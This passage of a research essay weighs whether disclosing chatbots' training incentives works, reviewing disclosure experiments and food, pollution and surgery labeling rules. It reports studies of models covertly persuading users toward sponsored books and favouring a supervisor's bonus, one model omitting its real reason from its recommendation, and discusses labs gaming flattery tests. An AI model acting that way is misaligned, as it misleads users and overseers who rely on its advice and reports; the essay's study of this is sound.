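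Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing if they were more than $5 off. One group of advisers earned money on the same scale, and a note under their advice told estimators so. Advisers in the other two groups earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, from $1 for a guess at least 50 cents too high to $5.50 for one more than $5 too high. Estimators were not told this in one of these groups, while in the other a note in large bold type told them that their adviser's pay depended on how high they guessed.

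Advisers also wrote down privately what they thought each jar was worth and could earn up to $2 more for being right, so their beliefs can be compared with their advice. One randomly drawn round determined everyone's pay.

| Average per jar | Paid for accuracy, disclosed | Paid for high guesses, hidden | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
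| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average advice by $4, although the advisers' private estimates hardly changed. The estimators' guesses rose by $1.33, which could be due to chance, but their errors clearly grew. Their pay fell by about a fifth, a result just short of statistical significance.

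### How much of the exaggeration listeners remove

Suppose a jar is worth v, the adviser inflates the advice by b, and the listener discounts it by d. The listener's guess is then v + b − d, and the error is b − d. Disclosure is supposed to help by raising d. Disclosure hurts the listener if b also changes and the absolute gap between b and d grows.

Most people undervalued the jars of coins. Advisers without a conflict privately put the average at $15.62, more than $2 too low, so the table shows inflation relative to both that figure and the true value. It also includes a second experiment, in which 261 people advised on or guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh.

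| Experiment and starting value | Conflict | Inflation b | Discount d | Gap b − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, from unconflicted advisers' estimates | Hidden | $4.54 | $3.35 | $1.19 |
| | Disclosed | $8.54 | $6.02 | $2.52 |
| Coins, from the true value | Hidden | $2.00 | $3.35 | −$1.35 |
| | Disclosed | $6.00 | $6.02 | −$0.02 |
| Houses, from the sale price | Hidden | $45,754 | $14,929 | $30,825 |
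| | Disclosed | $65,010 | $25,789 | $39,221 |

Disclosure more than doubled the gap between the average guess of the coins' value and what unconflicted advisers believed they were worth. It almost closed the gap between the average guess and the true value, but only because the extra exaggeration happened to cancel people's tendency to guess low. The average is misleading because high and low guesses offset each other, while the estimators who made them still lose money. Individual guesses were further from the truth after disclosure.

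The houses are a cleaner test because advisers valued them fairly accurately. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, which gave advisers a reputation to protect, and advisers copied out the disclosure by hand. When estimators knew about the conflict, they discounted the advice by about $11,000 more, but advisers inflated it by about $19,000 more. Estimators' guesses rose as a result, though too little to rule out chance, but their pay fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

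### Why advisers exaggerate and listeners don't catch up

Cain and his coauthors offer two explanations for the advisers' behavior. One is moral licensing, or feeling freer to act badly after doing something that seems honest. An adviser who normally holds back out of concern for a client may hold back less once the client has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the client to discount it.

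*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes follow-up experiments on both licensing and strategic exaggeration. People judged it less unethical to mislead someone after a disclosure, which supports licensing. The evidence for strategy was mixed. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected listeners to reject anything too extreme. Loewenstein and his coauthors concede that strategic exaggeration is a little illogical, since an adviser who cared only about money would have exaggerated as much as possible from the start. So disclosure can make advice worse only if something was restraining the adviser beforehand.

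Listeners can't easily correct for a conflict of interest, because knowing how an adviser earns money doesn't tell them how far the money has shifted the advice. A suggested number also tends to influence people's estimates even when they know they should ignore it, which psychologists call anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or too low. Some students first read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings had no significant effect.

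People who judge research for themselves seem to discount it when they know of a conflict of interest. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) estimates from surveys that a conflict reduces the value people place on a research paper by 39%. A discount that large helps readers only if conflicted papers are that much less reliable.

### Trusting advice less but following it more

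*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) reports a different way disclosure can backfire. In the first experiment, 120 pairs of strangers met beside a research truck in Pittsburgh. One person in each pair chose between two lotteries with small prizes, and the other gave advice. Nearly everyone in a pilot test preferred lottery A, but most of the advisers would get a prize only if their partner chose lottery B.

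When advisers hid this incentive, 42% of their partners chose B, compared with 76% when advisers disclosed it. Among people whose adviser had recommended B, those who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. People seem to have taken the disclosure as a request for a favor. The effect was larger when the prizes were worth more than twice as much, with 30% choosing B when the incentive was hidden and 75% when it was disclosed.

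*Insinuation Anxiety* (2018) reports that people also worry that refusing advice will imply the adviser is corrupt, regardless of how large the conflict is or whether the law requires disclosure. The worry weakens when the information comes from someone else. In the lottery experiments, 75% chose B when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 53% when the researchers told the chooser privately. The pressure also fell when people decided in private or could change their minds later.

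For chatbots, this is probably the least worrying of the perverse effects. People mostly use them alone, and few would feel guilty about depriving a software company of a sale. Someone attached to a companion chatbot might feel guilty, especially if the chatbot said it needed the purchase. A cautious lawmaker could require the notice to come from the app store or a regulator rather than the chatbot.

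### Experiments that found less harm or none

The finding about advisers in the house experiment has held up better than the finding about listeners. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported that experiment, and Sunita Sah repeated it in 2019 with slight changes on the listeners' side. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflict. Sah found little or no evidence that listeners guessed higher, guessed less accurately or discounted the advice more. She had to combine her data with the original data to find that listeners lost money because of disclosure.

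Other experiments didn't find the effect on advisers either. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that deceptive advice and mistrust were as common with disclosure as without it. Advisers reported that they didn't expect listeners to react drastically, and they found deception no more acceptable after disclosure.

In *Conflict of Interest, Disclosure and Vertical Relationships* (2019), Chen and Richardson had advisers recommend one of two assets to a client. A conflict of interest made advisers less likely to recommend the asset that was better for the client. In a 2018 paper on the same experiment, they reported neither moral licensing nor strategic exaggeration. The conflict harmed clients, but disclosing it harmed the adviser instead. The experiment had only 54 advisers, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

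Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what advisers think their role requires. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where people expected advisers to put clients first and increased it where they expected advisers to look after themselves. On this account, disclosure reminds advisers of whichever norm they already associate with the job. A chatbot company has no settled professional norm like a doctor's, and its staff could see themselves as advisers to the public or as sellers of a consumer product.

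### When listeners can leave or punish the adviser

In the coin experiment, estimators could not opt out, and advisers faced no penalty for bad advice. Church and Kuang (2009) changed both features in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*. They gave each of 101 investors 100 points and let them invest any amount in a risky asset. The invested points doubled if the investor predicted a hidden number to within 10, and halved otherwise. An adviser who knew that the number lay between 26 and 50 sent the investor a suggestion. Higher predictions earned the adviser more, but only if the investor invested some points.

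Some investors could also choose in advance to punish bad advice. An investor who chose this and then lost money paid 10 points, and the adviser lost 25 points if the suggestion had been more than 10 away from the hidden number.

| | Average bias in advice | Average error in prediction | Investor's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict hidden, no punishment | 20 | 22 | 93 |
| Conflict hidden, punishment possible | 20 | 23 | 102 |
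| Conflict disclosed, no punishment | 15 | 22 | 112 |
| Conflict disclosed, punishment possible | 10 | 14 | 134 |

Disclosure alone did not make advisers more biased, perhaps because suspicious investors could choose not to invest. When investors could not punish advisers, 22% of those who knew of the conflict kept all their points, compared with none of those who did not know. Disclosure combined with the option to punish produced the least biased advice and the most accurate predictions. Only 15% of investors in that group chose to punish, so the threat seems to have been enough to reduce bias.

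Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that results like these apply outside the laboratory. Church and Kuang's advisers knew a range that contained the answer, so any adviser who gave an answer outside it was lying, and liars were punished automatically once an investor opted in. Cain and Banker similarly criticize a study by Koch and Schmidt, in which feedback after each round exposed advisers who had lied. Real advisers usually have a plausible excuse. A doctor who takes money from a drug company may sincerely believe that its drug is the best choice, and a patient who does badly on it can't tell whether the money influenced the advice.

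Cain is defending his own earlier work here, but his objection is a good one, and it applies especially to chatbots. Any flattering answer could be an ordinary mistake, since models also make mistakes when nobody has rewarded them for flattery. A user who suspects that approval ratings shaped an answer could therefore almost never prove it from that answer alone. Tests across thousands of conversations could show a pattern, so Church and Kuang's favorable result might carry over to chatbots if a regulator could penalize a company based on such tests.

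### Conflicts that advisers can refuse

The coin advisers could not choose how they were paid. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested whether this matters and found the opposite of the usual result.

The advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned how many were filled. Their partners saw only nine dots and earned $5 if they guessed within 10 of the right number. In the first experiment, every adviser had a conflict and earned $5 if the partner guessed too high, or $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. In the second, advisers could choose between $10 for a guess at least 100 too high and $5 for an accurate one. The third repeated this choice with university alumni as advisers and added a group that could decide whether to disclose.

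| Advisers' situation | Took the conflict | Average inflation of advice, in dots | Partners who guessed within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: no choice** | | | |
| Hidden | All | 29 | 27.5% |
| Disclosed | All | 92 | 13% |
| **Experiment 2: free to refuse** | | | |
| Hidden | 63% | 62 | 14% |
| Disclosed | 33% | 8 | 35% |
| **Experiment 3: free to refuse** | | | |
| Hidden | 39% | 57 | 30% |
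| Disclosure mandatory | 16% | 23 | 51% |
| Disclosure voluntary | 24% | 32 | 52% |

The first experiment strongly reproduced the perverse effect. Advisers who had to disclose their conflict inflated their advice three times as much as those who did not, and their partners, on average, guessed slightly higher than the advice instead of discounting it. In the second and third experiments, advisers could refuse the conflict. Disclosure halved the share who accepted it in the second experiment and more than halved it in the third. With disclosure, partners also guessed correctly more often and earned more.

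Disclosure worked by changing how many advisers had a conflict, and it had little effect on those who accepted one anyway. In the third experiment, advisers who accepted the conflict inflated their advice by about 144 dots when the conflict was hidden and 146 when they had to disclose it. They showed no sign of licensing, perhaps because people who have chosen a conflict find it harder to think of themselves as honest.

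In the second experiment, advisers who refused the conflict earned an average of $1.79, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. Most of those who refused gave an ethical reason. When disclosure was voluntary, every adviser who had refused the conflict said so, and a surprisingly high share of those who had accepted it, just over half, disclosed it too. However, the researchers had arranged for partners to learn when an adviser declined to disclose, whereas an ordinary customer often doesn't notice that a disclosure is missing.

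This is the most encouraging laboratory evidence for disclosing optimization targets, because a company can avoid many of the conflicts that a rule would expose. For example, it can drop a reward signal based on thumbs-up clicks or decline to let advertisers influence answers. A disclosure that says only "we are a business that benefits when you use our product" describes a conflict that nobody expects the company to give up, because it can't easily stop needing revenue or growth. Sah and Loewenstein's results suggest that a rule should require companies to report whether they have specific incentives that they could remove. A company could then say publicly that it has no such incentive, much as OpenAI already says that it does not optimize ChatGPT's responses for revenue.

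The stakes are much higher for a company, though. An adviser in the experiment gave up a few dollars and kept a clear conscience. A company that stopped rewarding its models for user approval might lose users to a rival, and its managers answer to investors, who would notice the loss.

### Payments to doctors

Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from medicine, where many doctors receive gifts or fees from drug companies. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a paper on the perverse effects of disclosure, cites a 2012 survey in which most patients wanted to know if their doctor had received a gift worth more than $100, and most said it would undermine their trust. It also cites a 2019 study by Rose and colleagues, who found that disclosure made patients more aware of their doctors' financial ties but no more or less likely to attend an appointment. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study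 of cancer research in which more than 90% of patients had little or no worry about researchers' ties to drug companies.

The evidence is more encouraging for the parties whose conflicts are disclosed. Sah and Loewenstein point to Washington, D.C., where drug companies had to disclose what they spent on marketing, including gifts to doctors. Their spending trended downward from 2007 to 2010. A student association also encouraged many medical schools to adopt stricter conflict-of-interest policies by publishing grades for the schools' policies. Both results are what we would expect if disclosure works by making people avoid conflicts. But the drop in spending occurred in one city over a few years that included a recession, so it could have other causes, and Sah and Loewenstein say they cannot tell whether the doctors or the companies decided to cut back.

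In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) argues that policy should move from revealing conflicts of interest to resolving them. Conflicts created by gifts are easy to resolve because a doctor can decline a free dinner without changing how the practice runs. Changing what a chatbot's training rewards takes more work, but it is closer to declining a gift than to changing how a whole profession earns its living.

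### Chatbots that disclose a sponsor

Advertising gives chatbots a familiar conflict of interest. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. It also describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, when gently nudged by their instructions, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether telling people about sponsorship protects them. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a large catalog. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

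| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

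The warning and labels reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was far too little to undo the persuasion and was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so the warning and labels may have a small protective effect that it could not confirm.

The labels also left the chatbots' behavior almost unchanged. With or without labels, the chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly and attached caveats to the others to about the same degree. Their only new tactic was to occasionally present sponsorship as a sign of quality. People sometimes make that inference themselves. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers who saw a blogger's sponsorship disclosure could trust the blogger's expertise more, though less so when they stopped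 to think about it.

In this experiment, disclosure did not backfire as it had with the coin jars, but it also had little benefit. The experiment is a weak test of licensing, however, because the chatbots had instructions to persuade from the start, which left little restraint for disclosure to remove.

Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label without connecting it to what the chatbot was telling them. After the experiment, the researchers explained the manipulation and let everyone swap their book for a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 points even among those who had seen the labels all along, which suggests that they learned something new from the explanation. That fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that showing people a chatbot's actual instructions halved its influence. People can see from the instructions how the chatbot will try to sell the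 sponsored product, which they can't learn from a label that only identifies it.

Disclosure can still affect how people feel about a chatbot. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites a study in which people often missed personalized ads in a chatbot's answers, but trusted the chatbot less and found the ads more intrusive when it disclosed them. Telling users what to do may help more than warning them. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. Eventually, AI agents may also read disclosure labels. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites evidence that AI shopping agents respond differently to sponsored labels than to a platform's endorsement, so a disclosure rule may need testing on agents as well as people.

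### Who the adviser is

In the coin experiment, the same person had the incentive, knew about the disclosure and decided what to say. With a chatbot, the company earns the money, its lawyers write the disclosure, its engineers choose the reward signals, and the model produces the advice, perhaps months later.

Disclosure could ease the consciences of a company's staff, and this licensing is most likely to happen in a meeting about whether to launch a product. Suppose a tester objects that a new version flatters people, and a manager replies that the company already tells users it trains on their approval. The reply doesn't address the objection, but it may make it easier for everyone to go ahead. Going ahead could be easier still because the engineers never meet the people who will act on the flattery. Cain argues that groups are likely to handle disclosure no better than individuals, citing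 experiments in which groups treated outsiders more selfishly than individuals did. He calls this evidence plausible rather than conclusive, and none of it comes from AI companies.

Disclosure may also restrain staff rather than license them to act on the conflict. A dissenting employee can cite a written disclosure, and lawyers may worry that a public admission makes harm foreseeable. The effect probably depends on whether staff see the disclosure as settling the matter or as a promise to keep the problem small, which is close to what Sah found about professional norms.

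Models can show something like loyalty to whoever they work for without having to feel anything. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. The instructions told the model to report to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, but the facts were the same for all three. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and the forecast was either slightly above or slightly below that target.

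When the bonus was at risk, models recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget if they reported to the chief executive and 4.3 points more if they reported to the auditor. The difference is only borderline evidence of loyalty. The result was clearer in a follow-up experiment, where models recommended cutting 12.2 points more when the threatened bonus belonged to their own supervisor and 4.2 points more when it belonged to another executive.

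The models had instructions to be objective, and nobody asked them to protect the bonus. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that the bonus should not drive the decision, then recommended the cut to the chief executive on other grounds without mentioning the bonus. A generic disclosure of the conflict did not eliminate the effect, though some changes to the prompt helped. Five of the eight models showed a clear effect and three showed none. Several were already old when So and Imas tested them in April 2026, so current models may behave differently.

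A model could imitate licensing without feeling guilt, because it learns from human writing, which includes plenty of people saying "you were warned." To test this, a researcher could give a model a mild conflict of interest, tell it in half the conversations that the user has read a disclosure, and compare the advice. If the advice was more biased in that half, companies would have a reason to keep the disclosure out of the model's input.

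### Whether training could cancel users' discounting

Training could lead a chatbot to exaggerate as a strategic adviser would, even if the chatbot had no strategy. This is an inference from how training works, since none of the experiments above trained a model on the reactions of people who had read a disclosure.

Suppose a shopping chatbot earns a reward whenever a user buys the product it recommends, and a user buys if the sales pitch has a strength of at least 5 after any discount. At first nobody discounts, so a pitch of 5 is enough. Then a law makes the company disclose the reward, and users who read the notice discount every pitch by 2. They treat a pitch of 5 as a 3 and don't buy. Some of the chatbot's answers are naturally a little pushier, and those with a strength of 7 still produce sales, so training makes them more common. Eventually the typical pitch is a 7, which informed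 users treat as a 5, and they buy as often as before.

In the coin experiment's terms, b has risen by exactly as much as d, so informed users are back where they started. People who never saw the notice are worse off, because they now hear a pitch of 7 and don't discount it. If one model serves everyone, the caution of the few who read the disclosure could make the advice worse for the many who don't.

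A company could limit how pushy the model becomes by also rewarding accuracy, or by penalizing the model for drifting far from its starting point. Users might also find a pitch of 7 so obvious that they stop using the chatbot.

A reward for approval could work the other way. If users who learn about it start giving flattery a thumbs-down, training will make flattering answers rarer. If they believe the chatbot less but keep clicking thumbs-up, the disclosure won't change the model. And if they start giving a thumbs-up only to warmer praise, training will make the model's praise warmer. A company could find out which happens by training two copies of a model, one on ratings from people who had read the disclosure and one on ratings from people who hadn't.

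## How companies in other industries responded to disclosure rules

The fifth premise is that labs would respond to a disclosure rule by changing the target and not only the wording. Other industries have had disclosure rules for decades, and in several of them researchers measured what companies did as well as what customers thought. Some companies improved their products. Others improved only the number they had to report, or responded in ways nobody had planned for.

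Fung, Weil and colleagues argue in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004) that a disclosure rule works only when the information becomes part of the routine decisions of both customers and managers. Customers have to see it when they are choosing, and managers have to account for customers' reactions when they plan.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results at the door.

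In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used inspections, sales tax records and hospital admissions to study restaurant hygiene grades. They estimated that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the disclosure rule, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A had about 5% more revenue than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, which seemed to confirm that hygiene had improved, because more generous scoring by inspectors would not reduce food poisoning.

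To estimate the 20% drop, Jin and Leslie compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California, and used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison. The result became the standard success story for disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after its publication. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the drop in illness in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

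Ho and his coauthors reproduced the 20% drop and then showed that it probably had another cause. In the mid-1990s, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch, and the outbreak was fading just as Los Angeles introduced the grades. Reported salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles in 1998, but they fell by 40% in neighboring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants. When the researchers applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, they found an equally large "effect" there. When they corrected the model and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, they found that admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by about 17% in both, which gave no evidence that the grades had reduced them.

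Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline still stands out compared with central and northern California. They concede that it is not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That is possible, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them, and the egg outbreak is a simpler explanation. The reanalysis doesn't prove that grades have no effect on health. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the better designs would miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most admissions.

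Nobody in this dispute reexamined the effects on scores and revenue, so there is still reason to think that diners noticed the grades and that restaurants wanted good ones. It is less clear how much cleaner the kitchens became. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient, as well as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. A chatbot company that must publish its score on a flattery test could likewise raise the score without making the chatbot much less flattering, for example by training it on questions that resemble the test.

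Where customers see a grade also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when hygiene scores San Francisco already had were posted on the review site Yelp, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. A pop-up alert about the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received an alert were less likely to receive another.

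### Trans fat and the limits of a label

Food labels provide better evidence that disclosure can change a product. American food makers have had to list trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, on their labels since 2006. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated that Americans' consumption of trans fat fell by about 78% between 2003 and 2012 (National Agricultural Law Center, 2015).

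*Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* (Otite, Jacobson and colleagues, 2013) followed 270 products that contained at least half a gram of trans fat per serving in 2007. By 2011, 66% had less than before, and the average had dropped from 1.9 grams to 0.9. Most of the reformulated products were labeled "0 g", but half of those still listed partially hydrogenated oil among their ingredients. The FDA lets companies round anything below half a gram down to zero, so someone who ate four servings with 0.4 grams each would consume 1.6 grams of trans fat from a food labeled as having none.

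All seven doughnuts and all five muffins in the sample fell below half a gram but still contained the oil. The companies had met the number on the label, and further improvement would have earned them no credit. An AI rule with a similar cutoff, such as a duty to disclose any reward signal that makes up at least 5% of the total, would probably lead labs to keep many signals just under 5%.

Companies made the easy changes first. Average trans fat fell by 30% in the year to 2008, by 12% over the next two years and by only 3% in the year to 2011. It fell by 88% in frozen potatoes but by only 19% in popcorn, which had the most to begin with. Under the same labeling rule, some manufacturers removed nearly all of their trans fat and others hardly any. A near-ban later removed the rest. In 2015 the FDA determined that experts no longer agreed that partially hydrogenated oils were safe, and it gave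 companies until June 2018 to comply.

The label's share of the early decline is uncertain. Otite and colleagues had no comparison group, and they started counting a year after labeling began, so they missed companies that had already changed their recipes. Growing evidence of harm and direct restrictions on trans fat in some places may also have contributed. Blood tests suggest that Americans' average exposure fell by about half between 2000 and 2009, which relabeling alone could not have caused.

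A review of labeling research, summarized in FoodNavigator-USA's *Study* (2019), found six studies of how food makers responded to labels. They cut trans fat in their products by 64.3% and sodium by 8.9%, but did not significantly change total calories or saturated fat. Dariush Mozaffarian, one of the researchers, told New Food (*Effect of food labels on consumption and product formulation*) that trans fat and sodium are both additives, which companies may find easier to change than what is naturally in the food.

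### Chile's warning labels

Since June 2016, Chile has required packaged food to carry a warning on the front for each threshold it exceeds. At first, the thresholds for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams.

Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, followed the purchases of Walmart customers in Chile. Sugar per dollar spent fell 9%, from 27.3 to 24.9 grams, and calories fell 6%. To separate the customers' response from the companies', the researchers recalculated every purchase as if each product had kept its 2016 recipe. Part of the drop remained, because people had switched to healthier products. The rest came from new recipes, which also affected customers who never looked at a label.

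Companies changed their recipes where it was cheap. Yogurt and cookies faced the same government label and deadline, but companies reformulated virtually every yogurt above the thresholds and only 5% of the cookies that were due for a label. A low-cost sweetener can replace sugar in yogurt without much change in taste, but sugar also gives a cookie its bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble.

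Customers responded most when the label corrected a mistake. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, surveyed people's beliefs about breakfast cereals. Demand for labeled cereals that people had wrongly thought healthy fell 40% relative to unlabeled ones, and the drop lasted. Demand for cereals that everyone knew were sugary fell only slightly and temporarily. If this carries over to chatbots, disclosure would most affect a product with an undeserved reputation for candor and have little effect on one that people already consider sycophantic.

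Chilean cereal makers cut sugar concentration by 11.5%, and many ended up just below the labeling threshold. *Beyond Consumer Switching*, another study of Chilean cereals, found the same clustering and concluded that the new recipes mostly reinforced the law's purpose. In the 2023 paper's economic model, the labels would have been worth 1.1% of cereal spending to consumers if companies had changed nothing. New recipes made that gain about 70% larger, even though they also raised some prices. The model also supports a stricter threshold than one chosen only to inform shoppers, because companies will change their recipes to get under it.

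These results are better supported than the American ones because labeled products can be compared with unlabeled ones that had followed the same trend. The figure for the overall fall in sugar still comes from comparing one chain's customers before and after the law. The law also banned selling labeled food in schools and advertising it to young children, and companies may have changed recipes partly to avoid those restrictions.

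### Why bakers added sesame

A labeling rule can also make a product worse for the people it is supposed to protect. In 2021, Congress made sesame the ninth major allergen that American food labels must declare, starting in January 2023. Some bakers then added sesame to bread that had never contained it.

Companies that added sesame to their products did so to limit their legal risk. Suppose a factory bakes sesame buns and plain bread on the same equipment. If stray seeds get into the plain bread, the company may face a recall and lawsuits, and a "may contain sesame" notice doesn't excuse careless production. The company can clean the equipment more thoroughly, stop using sesame, or add a little sesame to everything and declare it. Adding sesame is often the cheapest option, and it complies with the law.

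Kalaitzandonakes, Ridley and Endres (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Allergen Food Labeling*, searched a database covering most American packaged food and found 240 products that added sesame between 2017 and 2024 and 182 that removed it. Breads and buns made up nearly 70% of the additions. More than 95% of the products that ever contained sesame had contained it throughout, so most of their manufacturers only had to declare it. Ingredient lists don't show why companies added sesame, but 59% of the additions came in the year the law took effect, and many involved tiny amounts. Several companies gave cost and liability as their reasons, according to *Bakery that makes Sara Lee and Entenmann's pushes back on FDA sesame* (2024).

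FDA head Califf (2023) wrote in *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages* that adding sesame to foods complied with the law but had "an outcome we do not support". The agency nevertheless rejected a consumer group's petition to stop the practice, The Columbian reported in *Sesame is being newly added to some foods*. Bimbo Bakeries went further and listed sesame on some breads that did not have it as an ingredient. The company wanted the same label on every bread with the same name, whichever factory baked it, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Bimbo Bakeries Defends Practice of Intentionally Adding, Falsely Listing Sesame as Ingredient*.

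An AI rule could create the same incentive if it penalized companies only for flattery they failed to disclose. A company's lawyers might then attach "this model may be trained to please you" to every product. The warning would protect the company from penalties without any testing, and its engineers would have less reason to keep approval ratings out of training. Users who wanted a chatbot without that warning would have fewer options, just as people with sesame allergies have fewer breads to choose from.

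### Who checks a nutrition label

Regulators do little to check the nutrition facts on food, although people who want "nutrition facts for AI" usually assume that somebody does. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes gaps in what AI disclosure rules specify, enforce and achieve, reports that 48% of products the FDA randomly sampled in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped using random samples to verify labels. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

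Besides the two injunctions in ten years, the agency may have corrected other labels by sending warning letters or pressing companies to recall products. But a company that misstated its vitamin figures ran little risk of going to court. Federal law gives consumers no right to sue over a misleading food label. Competitors can sue, and consumer groups have brought cases under state law, but Shen and colleagues judge that these expensive suits have done little to make labels more reliable overall.

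Trans fat in food fell despite weak enforcement, probably because laboratories can measure it. Otite and colleagues tested three products that were labeled "0 g" but contained hydrogenated oil, and found an average of 0.3 grams, which the rounding rule allows. A competitor or a newspaper could have run the same test, so a company that lied about trans fat risked exposure even without an inspection. No outside laboratory can test whether a chatbot company gives approval a weight of 20%, so weak enforcement would probably undermine a rule about training objectives more than it has undermined food labels.

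### Pollution figures that companies estimate themselves

A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Two years later, Congress ordered American factories to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. The public first saw the figures in 1989. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999.

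Investors seem to have been one cause. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the first report lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of its release. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most then cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This suggests that investors influenced the cuts, but companies with unexpectedly high emissions may also have had the most waste to eliminate. No comparable figures exist from before the rule, so nobody can tell whether releases were already falling. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which would have reduced some releases even without disclosure.

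The factories report their own releases, and they can often estimate them instead of measuring them. Fung and colleagues believe the program reduced pollution overall, but note that some companies may have switched to unlisted chemicals that could be more toxic, while others changed only how they estimated releases. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the factories' reports with readings from government air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large drops that factories had reported, and the reported figures for lead and nitric acid looked particularly doubtful.

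An AI company would have at least as much room as companies in other industries to change its disclosures without changing its product. It could merge a thumbs-up signal into a broader "helpfulness" score, which would remove the signal from the published list of targets without changing the model.

### Heart surgeons and their sickest patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan and colleagues, 1994) reports that New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41% from 1989 to 1992. The state collected the data and sent it to hospitals as well as publishing it, and some hospitals made real changes in response. But *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality after Cardiac Surgery* (Ghali and colleagues,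 1997) showed that the death rate fell by a comparable amount in Massachusetts, which did not publish such data.

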